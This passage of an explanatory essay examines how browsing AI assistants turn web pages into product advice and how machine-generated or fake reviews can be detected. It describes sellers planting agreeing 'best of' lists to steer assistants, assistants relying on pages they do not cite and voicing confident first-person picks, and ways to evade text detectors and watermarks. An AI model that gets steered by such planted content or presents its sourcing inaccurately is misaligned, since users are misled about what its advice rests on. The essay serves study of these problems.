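# Should an AI assistant say when its product advice rests on likely machine-generated sources?

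## How a browsing assistant turns web pages into product advice

A browsing assistant is an AI chatbot that searches the web and writes its answer from the pages it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all do this when a question seems to need current information, and so do Google's AI Overviews, which appear above many search results. About 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 were requests for product and service recommendations, according to an earlier usage study cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026).

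An assistant answers such a request by drawing on test reports, buyer reviews, "best of" lists and forum threads. Language models, the same kind of program that runs the assistant, now write some of those texts. A machine-generated source is a review or page written wholly or mostly by a language model, whether or not its content is true. Whether the assistant should tell the user when its advice relies on such sources depends largely on how it turns pages into advice, since the user sees very little of what it reads.

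In an invented example, a user wants a cordless vacuum cleaner for under $200 and asks an assistant which one to buy. The assistant finds a laboratory test that favours model B, a shop page with 400 buyer reviews of model A, a forum thread whose members disagree, and five "best vacuums" lists that put model A first. Four of the five lists share their wording and look machine-generated. Anyone who simply counted pages would choose model A over the model that the laboratory test favours.

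### From the question to the pages

Assistants do not search the web for every question. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same 1,000 prompts. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. When a model does not search, it answers from what it retained of its training text. Product questions usually lead to a search, but ChatGPT showed no source in about a fifth of the product answers that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues collected.

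ChatGPT also has a slower mode for purchases, which asks about budget and preferred features before it compiles a buyer's guide. One sample request in OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) is for a quiet cordless vacuum. OpenAI trained the model behind this mode to read trusted sites and avoid "low-quality or spammy" ones, but did not explain how the model tells them apart.

When the assistant does search, it usually rewrites the user's question into one or more shorter queries, reads the first results, and may then send more specific queries, as OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes. Google's guide for website owners calls a set of related queries like this a "query fan-out". Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, measured the rewriting by replaying 651 questions about American home internet service through ChatGPT's API, its interface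 for software developers. ChatGPT split each question into about four queries and kept 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of the queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. The vacuum question might become "best cordless vacuum under $200 2026" and "model A review".

Machine-generated text can influence what the assistant searches for next. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT often searches again for companies that appeared in the first round, and Amani and colleagues found that later queries take more and more of their words from earlier results. So if the first search returns lists that praise model A, the assistant may then search for model A by name and find even more pages about it. The links in the finished answer would not show that this had happened.

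The search service returns a list of addresses with titles and short extracts, called snippets, and the assistant can open some of the pages in full. The lists are long compared with what the user sees. Chen and Koudas used ChatGPT's API, the interface for developers, and counted 26 pages consulted and 3 cited per question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the same API and counted 37 pages returned and 3 cited. The API might behave differently from the consumer product, but Amani and colleagues studied chat histories donated by 613 people, in which ChatGPT's searches returned 43 addresses per prompt, Grok's about 41, Claude's 17 and DeepSeek's 14.

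Machine-generated text can enter most easily at this step. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that assistants more often cited those whose title and paragraphs closely matched the questions people ask. A language model can produce a page to match almost any question at almost no cost. Users also can't easily retrace the search. Of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved, 97% did not appear among Google's first 50 results for the same queries, although about half came from websites that did.

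According to OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, ChatGPT's shopping answers draw on other sources besides web pages, including prices and product descriptions that outside companies supply and responses that the model generates before it looks at any new search results. A merchant may have used a language model to write a product description, which ChatGPT may then simplify.

### From the pages to the answer

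The assistant then chooses which pages to cite, and search rank strongly affects that choice. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its own search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Part of this difference is due to position alone. When the researchers showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such preference.

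The type of page also matters, and this may be their most awkward finding for the question of disclosure. ChatGPT often consulted list articles, comparisons and Reddit threads but rarely cited them. At equal rank, lists had roughly half the odds of a citation, comparisons a third and Reddit threads slightly less, whereas brands' own pages had better odds than most. If the five vacuum lists lead the assistant to recommend model A, it could well link to the manufacturer's page without the user ever learning that the lists existed.

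An assistant can consult a page without relying on it. Amani and colleagues examined reliance more directly by breaking answers into single claims and checking which page, if any, supported each one. On ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims, depending on the platform and setting, were supported by a page that the search had returned but the answer did not cite. A model did the checking, and human annotators agreed with it 93% of the time. Some of those claims may have come from the assistant's memory and happened to match the page, so the range is better read as an upper limit on how often the assistants relied on pages they didn't cite.

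Memory influences product advice more than one might expect from an assistant that searches the web. In Chen and Koudas's data, when ChatGPT mentioned a brand that the user had not named, no cited page named that brand in 46% of cases. They also had small language models rank invented line-ups of five products, and told them that the brand names had been assigned at random and carried no information. The same product profile reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and in 39% under another. The test covered internet providers and business software and used only small models, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for vacuum cleaners. But memory comes from training text, and promotional pages about model A in that text could help the product without appearing in any search.

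Finally, the assistant writes its answer, which is itself machine-generated text. ChatGPT may include a summary of what buyers liked and disliked, which the model writes from reviews on public websites. OpenAI states that it does not verify the reviews or the ratings. The user would thus see the 400 reviews of model A as a short, fluent paragraph that leaves out whatever was odd about them.

### What the user sees

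Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined the assistants' finished answers in September 2026. They gathered 2,528 real requests for commercial advice from two public collections of chatbot conversations and selected 117 short questions about physical products. They submitted each question three times under five conditions: the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, the API of each, and Google Search with its AI Overviews. Of the 1,755 requests, 1,536 produced an answer. The consumer requests came from Dutch addresses. For the two chatbots, the researchers stayed logged out and began each request with a clean browser so that personal history could not affect the answers.

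The systems differed in tone. Among answers that recommended a product, ChatGPT stated a first-person preference ("my pick would be") in 79%, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT called a product the best in 73% of these answers, compared with 43% for Gemini and 48% for AI Overviews. An answer worded like ChatGPT's sounds like it comes from someone who has compared the products, but in the vacuum case it would be a summary of eight pages, four of them doubtful.

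The assistants sounded confident, but their answers varied when the researchers repeated a question. To measure the overlap between two answers, the researchers divided the number of products that appeared in both by the total number of different products named. Two answers that each name three products and share one would score 20%. On average, ChatGPT's repeated answers scored 18%, Gemini's 29% and AI Overviews' 42%. These scores are underestimates because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but the order of the systems is clear enough.

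Sources varied even more. By the same measure, ChatGPT's and Gemini's websites for the same question overlapped by 5.4%, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none in common. Repeating a question to ChatGPT raised the average number of websites seen from under three to more than five. A statement about source quality can therefore only apply to the answer it accompanies, since asking again may produce a different recommendation based on different pages.

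The consumer versions and the APIs also showed different sources. When the researchers sent both versions the same questions a fraction of a second apart, the sources overlapped by 12.0% for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. ChatGPT's API leaned towards manufacturers' sites and its consumer version towards technology magazines, while Gemini's API showed YouTube and Reddit far more often than its consumer version did. The researchers could not be sure that both versions of ChatGPT used the same model, so they do not say why the sources differ. Testing an assistant only through its API, as most researchers do for convenience, is still likely to miss much of what shoppers see.

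As to which pages assistants cite, the answer changes with the system and the question:

| Work | Questions | What the assistants cited or retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | What to buy | Magazines and review sites made up 57% of the websites shown by ChatGPT, 45% by Gemini and 25% by AI Overviews |
| Chen and Koudas | Home internet service | 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to providers' own sites, against 17% of Gemini's |
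| Amani and colleagues | Everyday chats on any subject | Reddit and YouTube led the results that ChatGPT and Grok retrieved, and were absent from Claude's |

In another audit, *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands*, Żatuchin (2026) counted 131,514 citations in answers about 66 brands. Wikipedia was the most cited website in 11 of 12 languages, but never received more than 6% of the citations. Overall, 82.4% of citations led to websites that the audit's classification did not associate with the brand. Nobody checked that classification by hand, and Żatuchin works for a firm that develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers. Amani and colleagues add that the pages assistants cite tend to come from more popular websites than the average page their searches return. Popularity is a weak guarantee of reliability, since anyone can post on Reddit or YouTube and some of the cited pages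 are machine-generated.

Users learn little from the links. ChatGPT's consumer version attaches its citations to the answer as a whole. Gemini ties them to particular passages, which covered a median of 39% of the text, and AI Overviews place links in the text and again in a side panel. Even with citations, users can't tell from the answer what kind of source it relies on, according to *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), which deals with doctors and other local services. Few users open the sources to check. According to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), an analysis of 68,879 Google searches found that 1% of people who saw an AI summary clicked on a source it cited.

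### Why sellers write for assistants

Generative engine optimisation means writing web content so that AI assistants will pick it up and repeat it. Sellers have good reason to try it, since AI tools are sending them more visitors, and those visitors are worth more. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic from AI tools to American retail sites around Cyber Monday 2026 was 91% higher than a year before. Using Adobe's data, Sugue (2026) reports in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* that each visit from an AI tool brings in 83% more revenue than other visits. Ordinary advertising is a poor way to reach these customers because software that browses for shoppers is less susceptible to advertisements made for people, according to Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026). Agencies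 therefore sell generative engine optimisation as a service. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied one such operation on Chinese platforms in *GEOHunter* and found that it favoured ranked lists with the paying client at the top.

Google advises website owners that "inauthentic mentions" help less than they might seem to. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found no benefit from several popular tricks, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions. Optimising for assistants includes much harmless work, such as a manufacturer rewriting its manual so that an assistant can find the battery life, but it also includes an agency planting several lists that agree with one another.

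## How machine-generated, fake and unreliable sources differ

A review written by a chatbot can be genuine, and even a fake review can describe the product accurately. Shoppers tend to assume otherwise in both cases, and an assistant that does the same will warn about the wrong sources.

A review is machine-generated if a machine produced its wording, and fake if it does not report a real experience of the product, whoever or whatever wrote it. *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance from Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, uses nearly the same definition of "fake". Someone who received a vacuum as a gift can write a genuine review of it, while a buyer who disliked it but praises it in return for a refund has written a fake one.

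Whether a source is reliable depends on how its text is linked to the product. A review is reliable about a vacuum's suction, for example, if it would have read differently had the suction been poor. A review that would have praised model A regardless of its quality is unreliable, even if the praise is deserved. Reliability also depends on the question, since someone who has owned a vacuum for two weeks can be a good source on noise but a bad one on battery lifespan.

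A product review can be machine-generated, fake or unreliable without being either of the other two. If an owner dictates honest notes and a chatbot turns them into prose, the review is machine-generated but neither fake nor unreliable. If a man who has never touched a vacuum poses as its owner and copies its run time from a careful laboratory test, his review is fake, but he wrote it himself and the run time is reliable. If an honest buyer writes after one afternoon that the battery will last for years, the review is unreliable but neither fake nor machine-generated.

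The first two properties give four kinds of review:

| | Reports a real experience | Reports no real experience |
|---|---|---|
| **A language model wrote the text** | A buyer of model A drafts an honest review and lets a chatbot polish it | A seller has a chatbot write fifty reviews by invented owners of model A |
| **A person wrote the text** | An ordinary buyer describes three months with model A | A seller pays a stranger to praise model A, which the stranger has never switched on |

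Reliability has no row or column of its own because all four cells can contain reliable and unreliable text, though hardly in equal proportions.

### Fakes by people, honest reviews by machine

An assistant that checks only for machine-generated text will miss fake reviews written by people, which sellers were buying well before chatbots could write them. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study of about 1,500 products whose sellers solicited fake Amazon reviews in private Facebook groups. Those sellers raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, while honest competitors lost sales. Lester (2019), in *Amazon tech with fake reviews rated 'Don't Buy' in Which? labs*, reported that some highly rated products, including ones with the "Amazon's Choice" label, did badly in laboratory tests by Which?, the British consumer organisation.

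Chatbots have made fake reviews cheaper to produce, but people may still write many of them. According to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?*, a watchdog firm called the Transparency Company analysed 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services in 2024. It judged nearly 14% of them, about 10 million, to be probably fake, and was highly confident that 2.3 million were partly or entirely AI-generated. Even if all 2.3 million were fake, more than three quarters of the suspected fakes showed no clear sign of AI generation. The AI-generated share has probably grown since.

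Honest reviewers also use chatbots. Bazaarvoice's *Research* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,300 adults, reports that 23% of review writers use AI at least sometimes to help them write. Among those who use chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 83% said they write the full review first and then have the chatbot improve the grammar and tone. Yet 64% of respondents said reviews written with AI are not authentic, and only 16% were very confident they could tell one from a human review.

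Bazaarvoice, which collects and distributes reviews for more than 13,000 brands and retailers, has a commercial interest in these results. It offers an AI tool that suggests topics to reviewers and a badge for reviews that pass its checks, so it benefits if shoppers accept AI help and worry about authenticity. The survey also relies on self-reports, and someone who fabricates reviews for money is unlikely to admit it. The survey is decent evidence that honest use of AI is common, but it can't show what share of machine-generated reviews is honest.

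Most of the people in that 83% would not count as having posted machine-generated reviews under the definition used here, because minor corrections, such as fixing a comma, leave the text mostly theirs. The polished review in the table is one that the chatbot has largely rewritten. There is no sharp boundary between corrected and rewritten text, and detection software does not find one either. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) tested detectors on academic peer reviews and found that none could consistently distinguish polished human reviews from fully generated ones.

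Review platforms disagree about whether people may use AI to write reviews of genuine experiences. According to the ABC News story, Amazon and Trustpilot say they allow it. Yelp also requires first-hand experience but forbids reviewers to write with AI tools. In 2025, its software filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews, about 2% of the reviews it received. Tripadvisor (2025) counted 214,000 AI-generated reviews separately from fraud. Yelp's rule is practical because platforms can examine a review's text more easily than they can verify the experience behind it, but it disadvantages honest customers who wanted help with their spelling. An assistant therefore can't treat a platform's count of "AI-generated reviews" as a count of fakes.

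### What a machine can keep and what it must invent

The table oversimplifies by treating experience as something a review either has or lacks. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (Ziv, Unger and Geva, 2026) shows why by distinguishing "user-centric" reviews, which begin with a customer's own draft, from "platform-centric" reviews, which a platform generates from ratings and product data without a draft.

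To compare the two, the researchers took 56,593 hotel reviews that travellers had posted on Tripadvisor between 2002 and 2012, long before chatbots were widely used. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote a refined version and a platform version of each review. It wrote the refined version from the traveller's draft and star ratings, with instructions to make the text coherent and consistent with the rating. It wrote the platform version from only the ratings and facts such as the hotel's name, location and class.

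The researchers then trained a recommender to predict how many stars a particular user would give a particular hotel. Without any review text, its root-mean-square error was 1.154 stars. Human reviews reduced that error by 12.1%, refined reviews by 10.8% and platform-written reviews by 8.8%. A chatbot that works from an honest draft therefore seems to preserve most of the information that helps predict ratings.

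The platform's reviews helped, even though nobody's memories went into them, because the ratings behind them were real. If a traveller gave a hotel five stars for cleanliness and two for service, a text written from those numbers conveys them, perhaps along with information about the hotel from the model's training data. It can't convey anything the traveller noticed but did not rate. The human reviews contained 193,493 different words, the refined ones 103,269 and the platform's 18,299. Some of the words missing from the platform's reviews were presumably misspellings, but a drop of nine tenths must also mean that many specific details were lost.

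Buyers often need specific details. Suppose a shop generated a review of model A from a real customer's five-star rating for "cleaning", and the text said that the brush copes well with pet hair. The rating would be genuine but the claim about pet hair would be invented, so the review belongs in both columns of the table. An assistant could reasonably use the rating and ignore the claim. Recommenders only have to predict star ratings, so the 8.8% probably makes these reviews look like a better source of advice than they are.

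### Hard cases

A machine-translated review can be machine-generated without being fake. If a German owner reviews model A and the shop shows American customers a machine translation, a language model chose every English word, so the text strictly meets the definition of machine-generated. But the experience is real, and the review is about as reliable as the original, apart from translation errors. Similarly, according to ABC News, some non-native speakers told reporters that they use AI to get their English right. A warning about "AI-generated reviews" would not help the user in such cases, and it would discredit foreign customers more often than native ones.

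A shop's automatic summary of its reviews is harder to classify. It is machine-generated, but it isn't fake if the reviews are genuine, because it doesn't pose as one person's experience and the CMA puts such summaries in a separate category from reviews. It can still mislead badly. In 2026 Which? compared Tripadvisor's AI hotel summaries with the guest reviews underneath. The summary for one resort in Cape Verde called its cleanliness "spotless", although the reviews contained 102 mentions of food poisoning.

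Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation and pointed out that users can open the reviews behind each summary. It also explained to Which?, plausibly, that its summaries report the most common themes, so a serious but rare complaint may not appear. Similarly, if 12 of the 400 buyers of the model A vacuum reported that the battery overheated and 300 praised the suction, a summary of common themes would mention the suction but not the overheating. The buyer would miss the most important fact in the reviews even if every review were honest and every sentence of the summary accurate.

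Better software can avoid some of this, since Google's summary of the same resort did include a warning about illness. Summaries can also understate praise. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), four models summarised Amazon reviews of electronics and changed the tone of the original in 14.5% to 34.5% of cases, most often from positive to neutral. Those models are old, and current ones may well do better. The result still matters for polished reviews, because rewriting an honest source can unintentionally shift its verdict.

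Suppose a website has a language model write a "best vacuums" list from one honest laboratory test. If the list credits the laboratory and copies its results correctly, it is machine-generated but not fake, and it is as reliable as the test. If it replaces the credit with "we tested 20 vacuums in our lab", it becomes fake in the sense used here, though its ranking is just as good. Neither version adds anything to the test, which is a reason to count the list and the test as one source, whether a person or a model wrote the list.

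People also write product lists without ever touching the products. A former writer for *The Strategist*, New York magazine's shopping site, recalled in Columbia Journalism Review that products "vetted by editors" had mostly been picked based on Amazon reviews, some of them fictitious. *The Strategist* disputed a figure in the article. HouseFresh, a site that tests air purifiers, alleges that big publishers do not want to test what they recommend, though it competes with them for readers. A list is fake if it claims testing that never took place, while one that openly compiles other people's opinions is only as reliable as those opinions. A warning that covered only machine-generated text would miss both kinds of list and make them look trustworthy by comparison.

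### When machine origin is a useful sign

Buyers need reliable sources. Fakery matters because it usually makes a review unreliable. Someone who never used the vacuum, or who was paid to like it, would have written the same thing about a bad one. Machine origin is less directly related to reliability, and one can object that it has no bearing on truth, since a statement about a battery doesn't become false because a language model wrote it. Bazaarvoice's chief marketing officer argues similarly that a ban on AI in reviews would also have to cover spelling checkers.

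The objection is correct about any single statement, but people believe detailed reviews because inventing the detail used to take effort that few people would make for nothing. A stranger who writes 200 words about how the dust bin jams has usually emptied one. A language model can supply the same detail in seconds. Machine origin therefore removes a reason to believe a review, without necessarily being a reason to disbelieve it. If the review offered no other reason to believe it, readers have little basis for trusting it.

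Some evidence also suggests that machine-generated reviews differ in what they recommend. Spero (2025), in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated*, ran 30,000 prominent reviews of 500 Amazon best-sellers through a detector, software that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-generated. It flagged 909. Of the flagged reviews, 74% gave five stars, compared with 59% of the rest. Reviewers choose the stars themselves, so the cheerful tone of chatbots does not explain the gap. It might arise because some flagged reviews are fake, or because satisfied customers are more likely to have a machine write their reviews.

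Amazon had marked 93% of the flagged reviews as "Verified Purchase", but the badge doesn't distinguish an honest buyer who used a chatbot from a paid one whom the seller reimbursed. Spero, whose company sells the detector, thinks the difference is unimportant because either kind of review may misdescribe the product, but that conclusion is too hasty given how much the refined hotel reviews retained. Removing all the flagged reviews, which made up 3% of the total, would lower the overall share of five-star reviews by less than half a percentage point. The effect could be far larger for a single product whose seller had bought reviews in bulk.

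On Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses, the bias seems to be negative instead. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) draws on 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 and looks at the weeks before and after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut its prices. It compares verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. After these dates, the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points more among unverified reviews than among verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points more. The change was driven by new models rather than price cuts.

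Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using the new models to attack competitors, though they add that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise. The evidence is indirect, because they did not identify any individual review as machine-generated. The reviews also did not become measurably more alike, though one might expect them to if many came from the same model. Still, the timing is hard to explain unless some people post machine-generated reviews for strategic reasons. Together with the Amazon figures, this suggests that machine origin can be a sign of a motive, whether to praise a product or to damage one.

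Machine origin is therefore most informative when a text claims first-hand experience without other evidence. If the four similar lists in the vacuum example say "we tested" but give no measurements or photographs, readers can judge that claim only by the apparent effort of the writing, which a machine can fake. If the lists say they compare manufacturers' specifications, it hardly matters who wrote them, because the assistant can check the specifications. And if the laboratory that favours model B used a chatbot to write its report, the buyer is no worse off as long as someone really ran the vacuums and the report gives the measurements correctly.

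## How well machine-generated reviews and pages can be detected

An assistant that calls a source "likely machine-generated" could mean several things. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of an instructor who pastes an essay into a detector and gets the result "98% AI-generated". The number could be the probability that a language model wrote the essay, the probability that the student used one at some point, or the share of the text that looks machine-written.

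Detectors rarely give the probability that a language model wrote a text, which is what a shopper would want to know. They produce a score, and whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold at which a text is flagged. Some products report a percentage that looks like a probability but is only the software's confidence score, which may not match how often it is right. The chance that a flag is right also depends on how common machine-generated texts are among those tested, which no detector can determine from a single text.

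### How a detector reads a text

Language models tend to choose predictable words, and most detectors exploit this in some way. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families. The simplest run the text through a language model and record the probability, p, that the model gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) after the tokens before it. The average surprise of a text with n tokens is then

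−(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A low average suggests that a machine wrote the text, but people also write predictably when they follow a formula, as in a legal notice or a scientific abstract.

"Zero-shot" detectors are designed to correct for this without training on labelled examples. One of them, Binoculars, compares how far the text departs from one language model's predictions with how far a second model's predictions for the same text depart from them, so that an unusual topic does not by itself make the text look human. The third family is classifiers, which are trained on large collections of human and machine text to tell the two apart. Commercial detectors such as Pangram, which Spero's company sells, are of this kind.

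All three can mistake familiar text for machine-generated text. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) used Binoculars to classify websites from 2014, long before chatbots. The sites it got wrong included one that hosted the Bible and a shopping site run by the computer maker HP. The Bible appears so often in training data that language models can predict every verse, and the HP site's text still contained standard disclaimers. Product pages are full of such wording.

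With a stricter threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human-written texts but misses more machine-generated ones. In one set of tests that He and Govindan cite, when the detector Binoculars was set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts instead of 5%, the share of machine-generated texts it missed rose from 20% to 27%.

### Why product reviews are difficult

Detectors are less reliable on short texts because they average over the words, and an average over few words is noisy. According to He and Govindan, Binoculars missed 4% of machine-generated texts with 256 tokens but 20% of those with 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. Most product reviews are much shorter than that. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* that a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products averaged 30 words, and only a tenth had more than 60.

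Meng and colleagues then tested whether people could tell such reviews from machine-generated ones. They took 25 of the Amazon reviews and had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model of the time, write 25 more, with instructions to vary the length, use slang sparingly and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. They showed all 50 to 288 British adults, who classified 50.8% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The participants recognised 65.8% of the human reviews but only 35.8% of the machine-generated ones. Participants who felt more confident did no better.

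Participants seem to have judged reviews mostly by how enthusiastic the reviews were. The higher a review's star rating, the more often they took it for machine-generated, whether a person or a machine had written it. This made them more accurate on positive machine-generated reviews but less accurate on positive reviews by real customers.

Seven language models from early 2025 did no better on the same reviews, with accuracies between 35.6% and 50%. Grok-3 scored 50% only because it labeled every review as human, and ChatGPT o1 labeled nearly every review as human, including those it had written itself.

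Newer models detect machine-generated text much better than older ones. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 general-purpose models who wrote each of 16,000 texts, 1,000 by humans and 15,000 by the same 15 models. Average accuracy was 52.0% for models from 2023 and early 2024, 60.5% for the next generation, and 93.7% for models from 2026. The 2026 models wrongly flagged 3.6% of the human texts and missed 13.4% of the texts generated by 2026 models. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 99.2% of the time.

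A browsing assistant runs on a model of this kind, so it could judge the pages it reads without separate software. It would have no special advantage with text from its own model, since Yuan and colleagues found that some models recognised their own writing slightly better than other models' writing and some slightly worse.

But the test was much easier than judging product reviews. The prompts typically asked for 150 to 300 words, at least five times the length of an average Amazon review, and did not ask the models to hide that the text was machine-generated. Meng and colleagues had requested spelling mistakes and slang, as a deceptive seller might. The 2026 results show that that team's finding about language models no longer holds in general, but not how well current models would do on 30-word reviews with deliberate typos. Long "best vacuums" lists are closer to the texts that the 2026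 models handled well.

The reasons models give for their verdicts deserve less trust than the verdicts themselves. Yuan and colleagues found that one model took clear organisation as a sign of a human author and another as a sign of a machine. Specific examples and technical detail sometimes led models to accept machine-generated text as human. The explanations may also be rationalisations, so if an assistant told the user that a list looked machine-generated because of its "uniform tone", the tone might have had little to do with the verdict.

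Detectors can do extremely well on reviews like those they were trained on. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, had six language models write 78,000 reviews of Google-listed businesses and services, using 50 prompts, three writing styles and 117 tones. They trained a classifier on this collection, and it achieved an F1 score of 99.98% on reviews they had held back. An F1 score is high only if the detector finds most of the machine-generated texts and wrongly flags few human-written ones.

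The detector did worse on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from RAID, a public dataset for testing detectors. This is a common problem with classifiers. Held-out reviews come from the same models and prompts as the training data, so a near-perfect score on them is weak evidence that the detector will catch reviews from a seller who uses another model or prompt. This matters for an assistant because it constantly encounters text from unknown models.

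### Honest writers who get flagged

Detectors may wrongly flag some people's writing more often than others'. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which *Who Wrote This?* recounts. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. When the researchers had an AI system revise the essays, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now included machine-written text. Those detectors are old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

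Park and colleagues ran 13 freely available detectors on a much larger collection. The editing company Wordvice supplied 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each with a version edited by a native speaker. The researchers could treat any flag on manuscripts written between 2018 and 2022 as an error, because they predated ChatGPT. Binoculars flagged almost none of the original manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2%, and a classifier called RoBERTa flagged 93.1%. The four detectors that directly measure a text's predictability flagged more than 99%.

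Each pair has the same author and content, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the language. If detectors generally penalised non-native English, native editing should have reduced the flags. It reduced them from 16.7% to 7.6% for the classifier MAGE but increased them from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, and the detectors that flagged nearly everything flagged the edited versions too. The bias against non-native writers therefore seems specific to particular detectors. One of the three researchers works for Wordvice. The manuscripts were also long academic texts, so short reviews by non-native customers might give different results.

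The 13 detectors did not include the leading commercial ones. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two of those, Pangram and GPTZero, on academic texts from 2023 to 2025. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the texts and GPTZero 8.9%, with much higher rates outside science and engineering. Nobody knows how many of these flags were mistakes, because some of the writers may well have used a chatbot. Any test on recent text has this problem unless someone recorded how the text was written.

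### Signs outside the text

Review platforms can use behaviour, not just wording, to detect fake reviews. According to Lerman and colleagues, Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and automated software identifies about 82% of these. The software examines hundreds of data points for unusual or coordinated behaviour. It can catch a paid human reviewer as easily as a chatbot, so it is more useful against fakes than a text detector, but it doesn't show who or what wrote a review.

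Timing and account history can also help identify machine-generated reviews. Lerman and colleagues found a short surge in reviews on Trustpilot after OpenAI released more capable models. They also cite earlier research in which machine-generated reviews came more often from accounts with little history. Neither sign is conclusive for a single product, because a vacuum cleaner can also get a burst of reviews after a holiday sale, and honest reviewers also start with new accounts.

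A browsing assistant sees only part of this evidence:

| Sign | Who has the evidence | What a browsing assistant can see |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase verification | The shop, in its order records | A badge, if the page displays one |
| Account history | The review platform | At most a public profile |
| Bursts of posting | The platform, including reviews it has removed | The dates of the reviews on the page |
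| Shared wording across sites | Anyone who compares the pages | All of it, for the pages it opens |
| Other pages on the same website | Search companies and web archives | Usually only a few pages |
| Watermark | The company that holds the key | Nothing, unless that company gives access |

The assistant is best placed to notice shared wording, because it has opened all five vacuum lists, whereas a shopper would probably read one or two. If four of them describe model A in the same sentences, they very likely have a common origin, though not necessarily a machine, since people also copy press releases. Different wording wouldn't prove that the lists were independent, because a language model can rewrite the same list four times at almost no cost.

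Detection also improves when more pages from the same website are checked. He and Govindan classified whole sites by running Binoculars on 15 pages from each and combining the scores. They tested the method on 10,000 sites from 2014 and 1,172 copies of such sites in which a language model had replaced the main text of each page. With one page per site, the method missed about 15% of the machine-generated sites. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of the human-written sites. It also wrongly flagged at most three of 328 sites whose human-written text a model had only polished. For single peer reviews, detectors failed to distinguish consistently between polished and machine-generated text.

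An assistant that opens one page per site would lose most of this benefit, but the company that runs its search index could classify sites in advance. However, the method needs 15 pages of English prose with at least 200 tokens each, which many small sites don't have. The free detectors also miss text from the newest models, and He and Govindan estimate that a commercial one would cost more than 300 times as much.

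Watermarks could in principle remove much of the guesswork from detection. A language model often has several equally good candidates for the next word and chooses between them at random. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a watermarking model makes that choice using a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the sequence of words fits it. Anthropic and other large developers are introducing such watermarks to comply with European law.

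Watermarks are less dependable for product reviews, however. Short texts contain few word choices, and factual passages leave little freedom in making them, so a list of battery capacities and prices would carry only a weak mark. *Look It Up* (2026), which proposes a new watermarking method, calls reliable marks for texts as short as product reviews an open problem. Sellers can also remove a mark by rewriting the text thoroughly, or use a model that doesn't apply one. Most of the 15 models in Yuan and colleagues' tests had no watermark at the time.

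Anthropic restricts its text detector to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, and to some business customers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Each developer has its own key, so an assistant would need access to many detectors to check one page. Even a positive result from Anthropic's detector would only show that Claude had processed the text, perhaps just to translate an honest review.

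### Machine-generated pages among assistants' sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often assistants cite text that a detector flags as machine-generated. They took 432 questions about politics and health from a public collection of conversations with AI search tools, and 280 about the environment from users of a climate chatbot. They entered all 712 into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract the text of 19,154 of them. The rest included PDFs, videos and pages no longer accessible.

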